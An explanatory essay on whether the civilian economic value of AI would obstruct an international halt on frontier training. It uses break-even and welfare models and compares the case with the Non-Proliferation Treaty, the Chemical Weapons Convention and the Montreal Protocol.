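# Civilian economic value as an obstacle to halting frontier AI, compared with nuclear, chemical and export-control precedents

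## What does it mean to halt a technology that people use and sell?

In arms control, rival states agree to limit weapons they might otherwise use against each other. These weapons usually share materials or technology with civilian products. Reactors and bombs draw on the same uranium, pesticide plants share equipment and chemistry with nerve-gas plants, and a rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead. Treaty negotiators have repeatedly had to decide what to do about the civilian industry.

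Researchers and some AI companies now discuss a comparable agreement for artificial intelligence, under which developers would temporarily stop building more capable models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that the signatories, including senior executives, wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

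One objection to a halt is that states may refuse it because of what AI earns and does for civilians, even if its military value is small. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) calls sustained restraint "probably unsustainable" because so many people benefit from the technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cites AI's "economic and military value" as a reason why authoritarian governments would not stop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that he has since called for coordination on the pace of frontier AI development. The strongest version of this objection is that civilian value makes an AI halt harder to agree on and maintain than any weapons treaty has been.

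Testing that claim requires separating the two kinds of value that Amodei's phrase combines. Civilian value is what a technology is worth to buyers, firms, workers and the public apart from any military use, including what they expect it to be worth later. A model that helps a radiologist read scans more accurately has civilian value. Military value is the advantage a technology gives a state in war, deterrence or intelligence, as when a model helps an agency break into a rival's computer networks. AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and the same model may well do both jobs. Economic growth falls between the two, since a richer economy can pay for a larger army, but it counts as civilian value here because governments would want it even if they had no rivals.

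Accounts of arms control tend to focus on military considerations. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre explain a state's desire for limits as a balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, and they conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. They do not include civilian value in that balance. This omission could matter a great deal for AI, though it hardly matters for landmines, which have next to no civilian buyers.

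### Training a model, running it, and stopping

A company makes an AI model by training it. Specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and adjust billions of numerical settings inside the model until it predicts the text well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Frontier training is the development of models more capable than those that exist now. Running an existing model to answer customers' questions is a separate activity, called inference.

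Serving customers and developing stronger models require the same chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research. In Gan's illustrative starting point, customers get 45% of the compute, research into stronger models gets 50% and safety research gets 5%. A halt cuts the share for research into stronger models to zero, so the other two can grow.

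A slowdown changes the same shares of compute by less. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which pacing cuts capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% then serves customers. So neither a slowdown nor a halt has to shut off the services that people already use. Gan also assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, which would leave more and more of it for customers. That seems optimistic, because a company that isn't allowed to train new models has less reason to buy chips.

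A halt is an agreed stop to frontier training, either for a fixed time or until the parties have met stated conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a slowdown and a full stop as milder and stricter versions of the same limit on the size of new training runs. The most detailed draft of a full stop is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

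That ceiling forbids somewhat more than frontier training in the strict sense. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so under the draft its maker could keep running it but could not train another with that much computation.

It also forbids research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted computing today could be trained within the limit in a little over two years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects that limiting computing alone would not pause AI development, because better data and methods would keep improving models.

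Much would keep working under the draft. Existing models would remain in service, and the draft expressly exempts narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Some ordinary users would still be affected, because anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, whatever their purpose. By leaving the chips in place, the coalition also accepts a shorter breakout time, the time a state would need to reach the forbidden capability from its permitted activities. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them.

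Existing models would also keep spreading through the economy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts major changes in the world even if capabilities stayed at their mid-2026 level, and describes companies of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in such forecasts. If the forecast is even roughly right, though, a halt would leave much of AI's present civilian value intact, and the loss would mainly be the future value that buyers and investors expected from better models.

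The size of that loss depends partly on when the halt begins. Some proposals would start it when an AI model shows a specified dangerous ability, called a trigger capability. The clearest candidate is recursive self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic says no system can do this yet. It also says a credible pause needs advance agreement on what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

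OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a series of measured limits instead. As Kaplan describes the plan, laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. No laboratory would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The text measure does not capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

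Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a danger sign because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, governments must control the running of models as well as their training. An early halt can leave existing services alone, but one that comes after the dangerous capability has appeared may have to restrict a product that civilians already use.

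The effect of a halt also depends on when and how it ends. Gan describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A five-year halt would mostly postpone the benefits of better models. Scher and colleagues would wait, potentially for decades, until researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of keeping AI systems to human purposes. A wait that long could mean that a patient alive today, or an investor with a ten-year fund, never sees those benefits. Finke surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol and found none that names the conditions for ending the agreement altogether, so the drafters of an AI halt have little precedent to follow. He suggests a fixed period first, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming.

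### Four forms of restraint

Governments have restrained technologies in several ways, and the ways differ in what they take from civilians.

| Form of restraint | What states or firms give up | What civilians keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning a weapon | Making and holding the weapon | The industry that shares its materials and plants | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Banning a use | One way of employing a technology | The technology and its other uses | Ban on blinding laser weapons |
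| Licensing trade | Free export of listed goods | Use at home, and sales abroad that a government approves | Missile Technology Control Regime |
| Stopping a civilian activity | The activity itself | Substitutes and exemptions | Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals |

Use bans burden industry the least, and they depend heavily on their wording. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the laser rule covers weapons designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power, so makers of surgical or industrial lasers can ignore it. A rule from before the First World War outlawed poison gas only when armies released it from projectiles, so it did not cover the chlorine Germany released from canisters at Ypres.

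Under trade licensing, the seller loses some customers but the product remains lawful. The Montreal Protocol went further than the nuclear, chemical and export-control precedents because it targeted commercial products themselves, with no weapon involved. Its parties agreed to phase out chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention are mainly weapon bans. Each rests on a peaceful-use bargain, in which states give up a weapon and keep, or gain help with, the civilian technology. Safeguards support the nuclear bargain through accounting and inspections that check whether anyone has moved civilian nuclear material to a forbidden use. Member states may still run power reactors, and many do, so the nuclear treaty is better described as a weapon ban with trade controls alongside it. Lamberth and Scharre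 instead place it among agreements that aim to keep states from the underlying technology, which fits uranium enrichment, since supplier countries guard that technology closely.

Civilian industry was always a factor in these negotiations. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement limits a military asset with at least some civilian use. In the weapon bans, though, negotiators worked around the civilian industry instead of trying to halt it.

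Like the Montreal Protocol, a halt on frontier training would stop a civilian activity. Companies train the largest models to sell them, and the halt would forbid that training whether or not any army was interested in the result. The draft by Scher and colleagues adds export controls on chips, but their purpose is to keep non-members from doing the training that members have stopped.

A halt is partly comparable to a weapon ban, and anyone negotiating one would probably present it that way. Superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would correspond to the bomb, and today's models to the power reactors that everyone may keep. The comparison is weaker for new products, because a pesticide maker that complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention could still develop a new pesticide, while an AI company that complies with a halt has to give up its next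 general model, which its customers and investors are waiting for.

The nuclear and chemical treaties can therefore show whether governments will let inspectors into a profitable industry, and on what terms. They are much weaker evidence on whether governments will shut down part of such an industry.

### How civilian value can obstruct restraint

The simplest obstacle is what a country gives up by complying. The more a technology is worth to a country's people, the greater the danger the country must see before a halt looks worthwhile. This would hold even if the country made decisions as a single person would.

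Countries do not reason that way, and a technology's civilian value also gives the firms, investors, workers and users who benefit from it reason to oppose limits, seek exemptions and press for an early end to any halt. They may prevail even where the country as a whole would be better off with the halt.

Civilian activity can also provide cover for cheating. A government or company may build up equipment and skill for a permitted purpose, then divert material, equipment or computing capacity to a forbidden one. How well the cover works depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, which Vaynman and Volpe call distinguishability. Integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, affects how much other secret information inspectors would see.

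## How much economic value would an AI halt put at stake?

It is fairer to compare AI with the nuclear and chemical industries at the time of their treaties than with those industries today, because negotiators had to deal with them as they then were. Reactors supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The chemical industry was already very large when negotiators were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, with world output of about $1.2 trillion in 1990, according to the UN Environment Programme.

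For AI, 2025 is the last full year of accounts. The business adoption figure is newer and comes from the payments company Ramp, which tracks firms' card and invoice spending on AI tools. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reported it in September.

| Sector | Measure | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Share of world electricity | 1968 | about 1% |
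| Nuclear power | Share of world electricity | 2024 | about 9% |
| Chemicals | World output | 1990 | about $1.2 trillion |
| Chemicals | World sales | 2017 | over $5 trillion |
| AI | OpenAI's revenue | 2025 | about $13 billion |
| AI | Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | 2025 | about $400 billion |
| AI | Weekly users of ChatGPT | October 2025 | 800 million |
| AI | Businesses paying for AI tools, in Ramp's data | August 2026 | 56.1% |
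| AI and other computing | Share of US economic growth that came from investment in computing equipment and software | First half of 2025 | 92% |

AI sales are still small. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about a hundredth of the value of the chemical industry's output in 1990, without adjusting for inflation. Other companies also sell AI, and OpenAI's 2026 revenue will be higher, but neither is nearly enough to close the gap.

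The four companies in the table invested about thirty times OpenAI's revenue in buildings and equipment, though some of that pays for ordinary cloud computing. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated the share of US growth. His figure overstates AI's part because it includes much computing unrelated to AI, and because the United States imports many of the chips, which the growth statistics subtract. Even so, a government considering a halt would have to consider the end of a construction boom.

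Nuclear power in 1968 resembles AI more closely than the chemical industry in 1990 does. Reactors produced little electricity then, and governments were bargaining over what they hoped reactors would become. Those hopes were partly met. Nuclear power supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s, before its share declined.

### What AI has delivered so far

Realised value is what people already get from a technology, and expected value is what they or their investors think it will bring later. Programming is a good field for measuring AI's realised value, because programmers adopted AI early and their work is easy to count.

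*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can install.

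The gains shrink because somebody still has to review the code, fit it to the rest of the program and decide that it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work at the next stage is 0.25. Extra code would be useless without extra reviewing if the elasticity were zero, and could largely make up for a shortage of reviewers if it were above 1. At 0.25, even an unlimited supply of code would produce only a limited increase in releases.

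Consumers may have gained less still. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not. A growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The study doesn't establish whether those apps are poor or whether people haven't found them yet. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the gain.

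Measuring the gain has become harder as programmers come to depend on the tools. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to compare work done with and without AI, but more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR thinks this made its estimate of the speed-up too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Still, developers who turn down paid work to avoid giving up a tool evidently value it, whether or not the number of releases rises.

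Revenue also excludes part of the value. Ramp found that the price of a million tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge for AI, had fallen 41% since March 2026, from about $1.15 to $0.68. A customer who pays less for the same answer is better off, even though the seller's revenue falls. However, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, quoted by Nolan, believes that AI laboratories have yet to build a product, apart from coding agents, that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers.

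On this evidence, AI has so far created considerable value for programmers, but its value to most other workers is uncertain. A halt on training would preserve most of this value, because the tools that Demirer and colleagues studied are already in use.

### What a halt would take away

A company's market value is roughly what investors will pay now for all its future profits. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year and investors discount future profits at 8% a year. If they expected profits to stay flat for ever, they would pay $12.5 billion. If they pay $50 billion instead, three-quarters of the price depends on expected growth, and a halt on training threatens that portion. The value of data centres also depends on expected growth, since their owners build ahead of demand, partly to train stronger models.

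Estimates of how much growth AI would bring vary widely. Nolan summarises three scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026. In the mildest, AI does about as much for the economy as the internet did. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the most extreme, output grows by 15% a year and unemployment rises well above the level of an ordinary recession. Anthropic doesn't say which is most likely, and its calculations don't account for whether people who had lost their jobs could still afford what AI produced.

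The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth within a decade. Moll lists five conditions that would all have to be met, including automation spreading faster than it ever has and AI improving itself through automated research. A halt would forbid that self-improvement. It would therefore cost the most if AI were otherwise going to produce double-digit growth, the scenario Moll and Imas find least plausible, and rather little if AI's economic effect were similar to the internet's.

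Customers could even gain during a halt, because the computing that now goes to research into stronger models could serve them instead. In an illustrative split in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), this would raise customers' share of computing from 45% to 95%. Gan assumes that the value of AI services rises with the square root of the computing behind them, so the services would be worth about 45% more.

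The chips may not be so easy to move to other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity, but also warns that if its needs changed, it might hold leased or dedicated equipment that suited them poorly. The amount at issue is large, since one laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, though some of that presumably pays for safety research and internal use.

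Not every customer wants the best model. According to Ramp, frontier models accounted for 45% of the tokens that businesses used, down from a peak of 53% in August, as companies chose cheaper models that were good enough for most work. Those companies have less to lose from a halt than investors who are counting on the next model to sell at a higher price.

Customers lose much more from a pause if the laboratory moves all its computing to safety research. Gan models a laboratory that does this for some months and then develops stronger models at its originally planned speed. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss spends 7.5 months on safety, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of their services over five years. In a more cautious version, designed to work even if safety research is much less productive, they lose 13%, including everything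 they would have received in the first two years. This version leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as an illustration, so the comparison is no more reliable than that judgement.

### A break-even calculation

A simple formula compares the value lost to delay with the danger that a halt removes. Let p be the probability that proceeding without a halt ends in a catastrophe that destroys all the benefits. Let T be the length of the halt in years, and r the annual discount rate, which is how much less a benefit is worth if it arrives a year later.

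Going ahead gives a 1 − p chance of the benefits. A halt gives a better chance of the same benefits, but they arrive T years later, which multiplies their present value by e^(−rT). The halt pays if it lowers p by at least

(1 − p)(e^(rT) − 1).

If p is 10%, r is 3% and T is two years, the bracketed term on the right is about 6.2%, and nine-tenths of that is about 5.6 percentage points. A two-year halt would therefore have to cut the risk from 10% to 4.4% or lower.

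This table keeps the discount rate at 3% and gives the reduction required, in percentage points.

| Risk without a halt | One-year halt | Two-year halt | Five-year halt | Longest halt that could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.9 (impossible) | 15.4 (impossible) | 1.7 years |
| 10% | 2.7 | 5.6 | 14.6 (impossible) | 3.5 years |
| 25% | 2.3 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 years |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 23.1 years |

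The impossible entries are those larger than the risk itself. At a 10% risk, a five-year delay would not be worthwhile even if the halt removed all danger.

The discount rate matters about as much as the risk. For a two-year halt at a 10% risk, a discount rate of 1% lowers the required risk reduction to 1.8 percentage points, and a rate of 5% raises it to 9.5, almost the whole risk. Private investors usually apply higher discount rates than governments use to appraise public projects, so a finance ministry could judge a halt worthwhile when shareholders would not.

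*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies racing one another and arrives at much the same rule for small delays. If one limit binds every laboratory, another month's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the accumulated hazard by more than the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%.

One of the formula's simplifications is that a two-year halt delays every benefit by two years. Development may partly catch up afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that halves its research share finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, because it reaches the later stages with more chips. If developers made up one year of a two-year halt, the requirement at a 10% risk would fall from 5.6 points to 2.7.

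A larger omission is ordinary life. The formula assumes that everything of value comes from better AI. But people would go on living and working during a halt, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would end that as well. Suppose better AI accounts for a share a of the future's total value and the rest is a steady flow that people would enjoy anyway. The required reduction is then

(a − p)(e^(rT) − 1).

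If better AI would double the value of the future, then a, the share of that doubled value that depends on better AI, is one half. At a 10% risk, a two-year halt would then have to lower the risk by about 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the risk, p, is larger than a, waiting is better than going ahead even if AI gets no safer in the meantime. Much of the disagreement among economists is about the size of a, although they do not put it in those terms.

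### How much risk would higher incomes justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, each year of using AI makes consumption grow by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. The 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the annual risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should not start using it.

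As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them, so at some point they should stop running the AI and risking extinction. The right time depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, however much people consume, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

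Jones also models extinction as a one-time risk taken when society adopts AI, with safe growth of 2% a year as the alternative. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
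| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

These cutoffs play the same role as *a* in the revised break-even formula. At γ = 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, so a society facing a 10% risk should wait. Even unlimited consumption raises the cutoff only to 7.1%. Economists mostly use values of γ above 1. At those values, the goods and services that better AI would provide are a weak reason to accept a large risk of extinction, however much investors would pay for them.

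Jones's model leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", extends it to cover pauses. The original code contained an error. In the corrected version, from August 2025, a pause is the best choice for some input values.

### Lives lost while waiting

In Jones's model, cures raise the acceptable risk far more than income does. If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. People who are already rich gain little from more consumption but a great deal from extra years to enjoy it.

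Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases the case for launching superintelligence entirely on longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. A 3% chance of living 1,400 more years gives an expected 42 years, so launching superintelligence would raise average life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching it would raise life expectancy only if that chance were below 33%.

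That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom also allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the answers are much less extreme. The following delays, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assume a 3% discount rate.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
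| 0% | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 29.1 years |
| 10% | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Discounting lengthens the best delay in this model, though it counts against a halt in the break-even formula. The benefit in this model is centuries of extra life, and discounting greatly reduces the value of those distant years but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If Bostrom assumes that life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch.

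Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays because it spreads the 40 years of remaining life evenly, as if everyone had a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Only 0.8% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people alive today are decades from death.

The difference between the actual death rate and Bostrom's matters for a short halt. One way to include deaths in the break-even formula is to add the annual death rate to the discount rate. For a two-year halt at a 10% risk, the actual death rate raises the required risk reduction from 5.6 percentage points to about 7. Bostrom's rate raises it to 10.5, which is more than the whole risk, so no two-year halt could break even. Even 7 points is probably too high, because it is correct only if better AI would have saved everyone who died in those two years. New treatments have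 to pass clinical trials and then reach patients, which Bostrom expects to take time.

Bostrom counts only people alive today, but including future generations would not necessarily favour waiting. When Jones gives the distant future more weight and assumes AI brings unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

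Bostrom argues that, for many combinations of assumptions, the best course is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then delay its wide release for some months or a few years. He expects researchers to make their fastest progress on safety once they can examine the actual system. His plan restricts deployment instead of training, so it would protect the investment in new models that a halt threatens. It also requires keeping a possibly dangerous model under control while people study it, which is the situation that Scher and colleagues want to avoid. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

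### Does waiting make AI safer?

All these results depend on how much danger a halt would remove, and the evidence on that is thin. Gan builds an illustrative scenario in which a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan took both inputs from the AI Futures Project, which gave the 40% for a government cap on each company's risk, not for a pause. By the break-even formula, a one-year halt at a 75% risk would need to lower that risk by only about 0.8 percentage points, so a 35-point reduction would be far more than enough. But the scenario assumes that safety researchers steadily accumulate knowledge that protects every later model. Nobody has measured how much a month of such research lowers the risk. If researchers learned nothing, a delay could add danger by prolonging people's exposure to the models already in use.

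Waiting can also show whether the danger is real. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch one by one to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may prove to have harmful uses, and some industries that have switched may then be unable to go back. For instance, schools might be unable to withdraw chatbots after learning that they harm students. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so society should adopt the technology first where the possible harm is smallest, then speed up adoption as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

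Their most surprising result is that faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption. They assume the harm grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also puts so much of the total value in the distant future that a short delay loses little of it. If this is right, greater civilian value does not always strengthen the case against delay. However, the result holds only if the damage after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits, and it concerns the use of AI, not its training. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so the result supports delaying risky uses of AI more directly than it supports halting training.

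Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that how fast society learns doesn't depend on how much it uses the technology. But some dangers may appear only when a technology is used on a large scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns both by waiting and by scaling up, and a regulator that doesn't know everything the company has learned. In their model, the policy with the best worst-case result is a limit on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A halt would be the strictest such limit, and the regulator would have to be willing to loosen it if the evidence was reassuring.

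### Who would bear the loss?

The break-even formula adds up gains and losses as if one person received them all, but people would have very different stakes in a halt. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than young and comfortable people do. A cancer patient, for example, may not live long enough to benefit from a treatment delayed by two years. Jones likewise expects poorer people to accept more risk, since extra income does more for them.

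The owners of AI companies also have more to lose from a delay than most people do, because they hold so much of the expected value. A catastrophe would hurt them too, but most of the harm would fall on everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms in that position adopt a dangerous technology too quickly. A halt could therefore benefit a country as a whole and still leave the people who would have to stop training worse off.

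## How did the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let a civilian industry grow?

In 1946, American officials considered a plan that would have barred nations and companies from the dangerous parts of civilian nuclear energy. It resembled an AI halt more closely than the treaty that eventually followed did. The plan would not have taken a nuclear power station from anyone, because nobody owned one yet.

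### The plan to own the dangerous activities

The plan came from five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check, but rejected the idea. They thought peaceful and military work on atomic energy were "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. Both need either enriched uranium, in which the share of the fissile form, uranium-235, has been raised above the 0.7% found in nature, or plutonium, which forms inside reactors.

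The consultants estimated that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors to check on people as well as instruments. The inspectors would see industrial secrets, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also expected the inspectors to fall behind the science, because able researchers would not want a job auditing other people's work. Without such researchers, the agency could not find a factory that used a principle it didn't know about.

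Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would mine the uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that make plutonium and do all research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would no longer have to work out what the owner meant to do with the ore.

Nations and companies would keep the activities that the consultants considered safe. These included radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which contains an added substance that makes it useless for bombs until someone removes it. Barnard and colleagues thought a government that seized the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons, which is an early estimate of breakout time. But the safe reactors would depend on dangerous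 ones for their fuel, and the dangerous ones would generate electricity as they made it. About half of all atomic power would therefore be an international monopoly, and the rest would be open to competition.

Denaturing turned out not to work for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with plutonium of the kind power reactors produce. Barnard and colleagues had warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move, and this was one reason they wanted an agency with enough expertise to redraw it. The computing ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for AI has the same weakness, because better training methods would make it less effective.

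The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, according to a newspaper report from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

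The two governments also disagreed about who should give up what first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch's plan had the United States reducing its arsenal in stages as international control took effect, while the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiations. Both positions were about military value. Expected civilian value also played some part, since the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected in 1947 that the authority would interfere in his country's economy. But no nuclear industry lobbied against the plan, so its failure is poor evidence that commercial interests defeat this kind of control.

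### Atoms for Peace and the treaty's exchange

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed spreading civilian nuclear technology instead of placing it under common ownership. Under his Atoms for Peace plan, governments would give fissile material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Little came of the shared stock, but the proposal led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The United States, Canada and other suppliers also provided research reactors and trained foreign scientists under agreements with individual countries.

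The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's board can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. Thirteen of the board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, so the countries with the largest nuclear industries help run the agency that inspects the industry.

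The Non-Proliferation Treaty built on this arrangement. It distinguishes the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all others. The peaceful-use bargain rests on four of the eleven articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

- **Article II.** States without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, acquire them or seek help in making them.
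- **Article III.** The same states accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Every party also promises to export nuclear material, and equipment specially designed for making or processing it, only if the material will be under safeguards. The safeguards must avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of the parties.
- **Article IV.** All parties keep an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they respect the ban on weapons. Those able to help others develop it promise to do so.
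- **Article VI.** All parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

Article VI sets no timetable for disarmament, and the five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals. The other members have gained more tangible benefits from the civilian provisions of Article IV, along with some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs.

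Article IV does not list which technologies count as peaceful, so a member may enrich uranium or extract plutonium if it declares these activities and makes no weapon. Barnard and colleagues had wanted to remove both activities from national control. Article X also allows a country to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A government could therefore build civilian plants lawfully and then withdraw with much of the work towards a bomb already done.

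### How inspectors check for diversion

Safeguards begin when a government declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each plant. Inspectors then visit to check that each plant matches its design, since a hidden pipe could carry material past the instruments.

The operator then keeps accounts much as a warehouse does. For each plant, or each section of a large one, the operator records the opening stock, everything that enters and leaves, and the closing stock. The amount of material unaccounted for is

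(opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

This should be zero, but it rarely is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes.

Inspectors compare the operator's books with the government's reports, count and weigh a sample of the containers, and send small specimens to a laboratory. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a store. Power reactors are fairly easy to check because their fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count.

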